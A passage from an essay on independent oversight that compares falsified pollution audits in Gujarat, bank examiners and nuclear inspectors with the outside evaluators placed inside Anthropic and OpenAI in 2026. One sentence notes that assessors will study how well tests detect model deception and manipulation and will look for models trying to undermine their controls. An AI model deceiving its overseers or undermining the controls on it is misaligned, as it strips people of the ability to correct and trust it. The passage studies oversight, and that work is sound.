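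These auditors knew the pollution limit well enough to invent readings just below it, so they hadn't learned to see pollution as normal. This is the knowing silence described earlier for raters, and the experiment shows that it can respond strongly to a change in incentives. The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

Gujarat already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the false reports continued, presumably because the next firm wanted the plant's business just as much. So replacing an auditor does little good if the replacement has the same reasons to please the client.

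AI companies could copy some of this, for example by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the auditors. Rewarding accuracy would be harder, because nobody can check a judgement about humiliation the way the engineers checked pollution, by taking a second reading.

### Assessors inside AI companies

Outsiders have found faults in AI systems that the developers had missed. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but one was wrong about darker-skinned women 34.7% of the time. Buolamwini, who is Black, had become interested in the subject when face-detection software did not detect her face until she put on a white mask. Once the researchers had counted the errors for each group separately, nobody had to debate whether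 they were errors, but a harm that insiders saw as normal would have been harder to prove.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) draws lessons about AI from audits in fields such as finance, health and environmental regulation. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to hold developers to account, and that much depends on how they are designed.

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic provides office space and equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.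 Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research describes its own in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with no announced end date | A team on site for six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Training, testing and internal use of models, within agreed limits |
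| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic can require some redactions | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results about internal-only models stay private | Apollo publishes reports and can explain the limits on its work |

Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which avoids the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

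Critics think OpenAI has offered too little. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of the company's promise. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same complaint in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he praises the choice of assessors. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

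One argument for placing assessors inside a company is that they could notice what insiders take for granted. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. An assessor who only receives the finished model can't see those norms.

At least one case suggests that outsiders will read a company's evidence differently. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. But Anthropic and METR were disagreeing about how to describe a number they could both see.

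None of the published plans mentions checking whether human raters have missed harms their institutions treat as normal. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, and Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to undermine the controls on them. An assessor examining the raters would need the rating guidelines, every individual rating, including those the company had discarded, and a sample of answers that all the raters had passed. People other than the original raters would then have to read that sample.

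The assessors might not be different enough from the insiders. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, and quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Social ties don't prove that METR's judgement is poor. But METR researchers share a field with Anthropic's staff, roughly as a doctor from another hospital shares a profession with the doctors on a maternity ward. Someone from a kitchen workers' union would come from outside the field and might see the problem with the kitchen answer at once, though they would need help to understand how a rating affects a model.

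### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have a mixed record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its examiners hadn't done more to restrain the banks. Beim interviewed the Fed's staff and described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and hesitated to disagree with colleagues. One employee told him they had seen this deference set in within three weeks of starting the job.

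Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She secretly recorded senior colleagues pressing her to soften that finding. The Fed dismissed her after seven months but denied that her findings were the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit. Although this is a single disputed case, her account resembles the factory audits in that an experienced newcomer objected to something existing staff were prepared to accept.

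In a 2014 study, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared state and federal regulators of American banks. The regulators took turns examining the same banks on a schedule set by law, so neither could choose the easier ones. Federal regulators lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state regulators did. The study found that state regulators gave more weight to the local economy, and found no evidence that they were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. This suggests that being close to an institution can make a regulator more lenient without any corruption. However, the study compared two kinds of agency, not examiners who had spent different amounts of time inside a bank.

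The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tries to prevent this kind of closeness. It stations inspectors at nuclear plants full time but normally moves them within seven years to keep them objective. There doesn't seem to be a controlled comparison of plants with and without this rule, and one well-known failure shows a problem that moving inspectors can't solve.

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the pressure. Congress's audit office reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid and air filters clogged with the same substance. They hadn't realised these could be signs of a serious problem, so they didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have recognised the danger.

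According to the audit office, the inspectors didn't know what the deposits could mean. If they had instead grown used to the deposits, Diane Vaughan might have called it normalisation of deviance. A newly arrived inspector with the same training would probably have walked past the deposits too. Rotating inspectors helps when they have grown too used to a place, but it doesn't teach them what to look for.

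Rotation also has a drawback, since a new inspector needs time to learn how a complicated site works. Six weeks at OpenAI may be too short for assessors either to absorb the company's habits or to discover them. The factory audits suggest keeping experienced assessors and moving them between companies. However, only a few companies build the most advanced models, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many of the new colleagues an assessor met by moving between these companies would have learned what counts as a harmful answer in much the same places.
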